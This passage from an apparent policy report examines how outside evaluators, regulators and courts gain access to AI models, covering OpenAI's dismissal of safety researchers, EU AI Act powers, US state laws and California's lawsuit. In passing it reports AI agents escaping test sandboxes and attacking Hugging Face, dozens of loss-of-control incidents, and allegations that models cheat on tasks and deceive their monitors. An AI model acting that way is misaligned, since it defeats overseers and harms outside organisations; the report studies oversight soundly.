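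Contracts can't remove every pressure on evaluators. In a statement about its Hugging Face report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. But METR and Redwood Research told readers that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Reuters reports that they worried a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they wrote and edited it. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but readers can't tell how the report would have read without it.

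More than 200 researchers, including Hinton, have signed the evaluators' September open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Even embedded evaluators who control their findings can face financial pressure if they have other significant business with the developer, which the condition discussed in the previous section would rule out. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing equipment and office space. Transluce also needs OpenAI's agreement for the broader assessment planned for 2027.

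### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers mentioned in the previous section. Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job "because of the way I communicated with METR", but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He took this to suggest that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denies.

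Both men suspect another motive. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni says the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

OpenAI gives a different explanation. It says an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*), but it has not said publicly what else they did.

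Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Both could also be partly right, since an employee whose job is to help outside investigators could break a confidentiality rule while doing it, especially if nobody has written down what the investigators may see.

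Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. But OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including continued work with outside evaluators, and it signed an agreement with METR in November.

The effect on other employees may last longer. Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has surveyed the staff. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, a cautious employee could conclude that it is safer to tell assessors as little as possible. To reduce that fear, OpenAI could give staff written rules, before an assessment begins, on what they may share, and let them report concerns to an assessor without telling the company first.

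## What does the law make developers open, and what testing does it allow?

European Union law lets the European Commission demand a general-purpose model's source code and weights, along with any access the developer gives its own employees. In early December 2026, however, the Commission said it had so far only sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's break-ins. American states rely more on published documents, lawsuits and, from 2028 in Illinois, yearly audits. Unauthorised outside testers can still lose their accounts, and they could be prosecuted for some tests.

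### The Commission's access to general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for AI systems built for a particular use. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises the general-purpose models. It gained its enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

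The AI Office normally starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91 of the act, and developers face fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lets the office evaluate a model directly if the developer's answers are not enough to show whether it complies with the act. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks", especially after a warning from the act's panel of scientific experts.

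The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access through an API (an interface that lets software send queries to the model) or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

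Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. In July, the European Commission filled this gap with detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access may now include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. This goes beyond white-box access. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

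The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which keeps the developer from training its product on the test requests.

Neither text mentions filters. The Commission could probably study them through its access to the hosting infrastructure, but a developer might argue that a filter isn't part of the model. The rules don't mention interviews with staff either, so evaluators might have to rely on documents to learn why the developer made a decision.

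### Who evaluates, and who learns the results

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research, which have agreements with leading developers, would have to explain those ties. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, which is probably wise in such a small field. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

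Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the act to keep trade secrets confidential. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* expressly includes source code. The article exempts cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, among others. Experts must maintain suitable security throughout their appointment.

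These duties weaken the argument that developers cannot show their secrets to anyone. But neither Article 92 nor the July rules require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. The public might learn only that the Commission had fined a developer or closed a case.

### How the Commission has used these powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on 29 August according to Mondaq or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

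The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again after the AI agents' sandbox escapes that summer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes can't report what their own agents are doing because they don't know about it.

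The Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, or possibly January, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So there appears to be no public record yet of the Commission using Article 92, which gives it the power to look inside a model.

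The Commission might also lose an argument about whether the act applies. The act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of experimental models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the act reaches. Bloomberg's sources describe the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission's strongest powers would begin only after some of the most dangerous testing had finished.

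If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, it can also keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the act.

### Source code of high-risk systems

The AI Act classes some systems as "high-risk" because of how they are used, for example to decide who gets a job or a loan. National authorities supervise most of these systems. The Act's *Article 74* gives these authorities full access to a system's documentation and the data used to train and test it, as far as they need it for their work.

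Authorities get source code only if they meet two further conditions. They must need the code to judge whether the system meets the act's requirements, and they must already have tried testing and checking the documents and data, or shown that this was not enough. An authority that suspects a hidden exception in the code therefore has to work through the other evidence first. This protects the developer's secrets but could waste time, since tests can easily miss such an exception.

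These paragraphs don't mention weights, so an authority would have to rely on testing to judge how well a trained safeguard works.

The power will matter little before the end of 2027. According to the European Parliament's summary of this year's changes to the act, the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. Most chatbots and image tools aren't high-risk in any case.

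### The ban on fake nudes

An EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 is more relevant to Grok's image tool. It covers AI systems that generate child abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its yearly worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

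General image tools remain legal. The Council of the European Union (2026) says in the explanatory part of the amending law that a company whose tool isn't meant for such images must take "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them. The phrase doesn't specify how often a safeguard may fail or what evidence a company must have that the safeguard works. The Commission has published draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

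The amending law also gives the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems made by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. Standalone Grok appears to fit that description. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office can now inspect companies' premises and accept binding commitments from them. If it used these powers on xAI, it could ask for the records that the Canadian regulator never received.

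### Why regulatory sandboxes are a different thing

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2027, alone or with other countries. "Sandbox" here means a supervised programme in which a company develops and tests a new system for a limited time before selling it, not the kind of sandbox from which AI agents escaped. Companies choose whether to join.

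The company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority advises the company on how to comply with the law. The authority can suspend the tests if they reveal a serious risk that nobody can reduce. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined for breaking the AI Act, though it still has to pay for any damage to others.

The company also influences who learns the results. The authority writes an exit report, but under the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, even the Commission needs the company's agreement to read it. The report can become public only if both the company and the authority agree. Authorities must still publish yearly reports or summaries on how their sandboxes are working.

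These rules make sense for their purpose, since a small company is more likely to ask for help if it doesn't fear a fine or bad publicity. But they give outsiders no right to enter a developer's test environment, see its previous tests or choose which product to examine. A company worried about what an authority might find can choose not to take part.

Spain seems to be furthest ahead. It opened its sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems and used the experience to write guidelines for other companies, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The AI Office may also set up its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

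### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The act does not require an outside audit, so people who read a published plan have no independent confirmation that the company follows it.

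Illinois' SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028, which New York left out. A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than any one model, because developers can replace a model or its filters several times between audits. The audits' value will also depend on whether auditors can see test records and speak to staff, or mainly check that the required documents exist.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI products. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by its product. That would have given developers a strong reason to give certifiers access, but also a reason to pick the least demanding certifier, so the state's choice of organisations would have been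 crucial.

As drafted that same year, AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with a state agency, appear on a public list and follow rules on independence. It would not have required any developer to have an audit. The two bills would have worked better together, since an audit rule needs trustworthy auditors, and registering them serves little purpose unless there are audits for them to do.

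The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses some of the same issues but isn't legally binding. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The government can't fine a company for ignoring the accord, or order it to open its records on that basis.

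Even when safety practices are voluntary, a state may be able to sue a company for deception if the company tells the public that it follows them and doesn't. California is now making a similar argument against OpenAI.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its safety practices. He sued under California's laws against unfair or fraudulent business practices and against public nuisances, which are acts that interfere with rights shared by a whole community.

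Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, in his view, OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems that monitor them.

According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap doesn't by itself prove deception, because some of the other incidents may have been trivial, or OpenAI may have used a narrower definition in public. But nobody outside the company could have asked about the gap without the larger number, which emerged from an official investigation.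 Bonta's office had sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, on 30 September.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers may have the same problem, and their models did break into real organisations, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's public statements were misleading.

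California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it might count violations in a way that produces a much larger sum. Orders that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

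The case could also reveal a great deal, because each side in an American civil case can normally demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Unlike with Apollo, OpenAI could not choose which employees the state questions. But a judge can keep sensitive material secret, the parties might settle first, and the case began only after the attack.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

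Some trade agreements limit governments' power to demand source code. Countries originally wanted these clauses to stop other governments from making foreign companies hand over their software in order to enter a market. Under Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government may not require access to source code owned by a company from another member country, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software.

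The same article lets regulators and courts demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Mexico could therefore ask for a filter's code while investigating a particular harm, but it would have more trouble requiring every American developer to file its source code before launch. The clause protects only companies from the other countries, so it doesn't stop California from demanding code from a Californian company.

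Article 207 of the trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom has an exception that lets regulators require access under laws protecting the public's safety online. The corresponding clause in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, applies only to mass-market software. It has no comparable exception for investigations, so regulators are less certain what access they can require.

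These clauses may already have influenced the AI Act. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, used a freedom of information request to obtain internal Commission documents, which show that the trade department made several requests about the draft act to the digital policy department. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, these requests led to narrower access for public authorities and outside auditors because of a digital trade agreement. The conditions in Article 74 look consistent with this, as they require a reasoned request about a particular system.

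In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for such clauses in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted to leave room for domestic regulation. It is also unclear whether the clauses protect weights, which are numbers produced by training rather than code that somebody wrote. If they don't, a government could still demand the weights.

### Permission to test

The powers described so far belong to officials and the people they appoint. Independent researchers testing a public product must follow the developer's terms of use, which usually forbid attempts to get past its safeguards. If a researcher sends 1,000 requests for weapons instructions to test a filter, the developer's monitoring can't easily distinguish this from an attack and may close the account after the first few. In some countries, getting around technical protections could also break computer crime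 or copyright laws.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers for a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow responsible rules for reporting flaws. They also asked for a technical safe harbour that would keep these researchers from losing their accounts, because a ban can end a project even if nobody goes to court. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

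Developers already offered selected researchers special access, but a company that chooses who gets access can exclude its harshest critics. If developers promised protection more broadly, criminals would claim it too. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues therefore suggested letting independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or giving researchers a fair way to appeal against a ban.

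Efforts to protect researchers from legal action have had modest results. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting research into the trustworthiness of AI from a copyright rule, partly because it found that the rule didn't cause the researchers' main obstacles, such as account bans. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne published a standard promise that developers can adopt to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not take legal action over it. The US Justice Department has also had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research as computer crime.

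None of these gives researchers a general right to test. HackerOne's promise binds only the companies that adopt it. A prosecutor's policy can change, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. It was also written for security flaws, and a chatbot producing a racist insult or a fake nude may not count as one.

### Testing for child abuse images

Some tests could be crimes even with the company's permission. A tester who gets an image model to produce a sexual picture of a child may have made illegal material, even if they did it to prove that the safeguard failed. Testers can use a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did, but this can't fully show how a commercial product responds to the real request.

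In November 2025 the UK government proposed an exception through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test, without committing an offence, whether a model can produce child abuse images. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

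The exception covers only designated testers, so a well-meaning university researcher or journalist without a designation would remain at legal risk. The amendment authorises nobody until ministers choose the testers and set the conditions. These limits are easier to justify here than for most other tests, because the images are harmful in themselves and a looser rule could give offenders an excuse. The amendment also permits testing without requiring it, so a developer that doesn't want to know how its model performs could choose not to test it.

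EU law leaves much of the decision about which testing is lawful to individual countries. According to the Council's explanation, the new ban does not prevent testing for compliance where national law recognises that the tester acted lawfully. The same test could therefore be legal in one EU country and a crime in another. A developer that has to show "reasonable and adequate" safeguards throughout the EU may need to choose carefully which country it tests them in.
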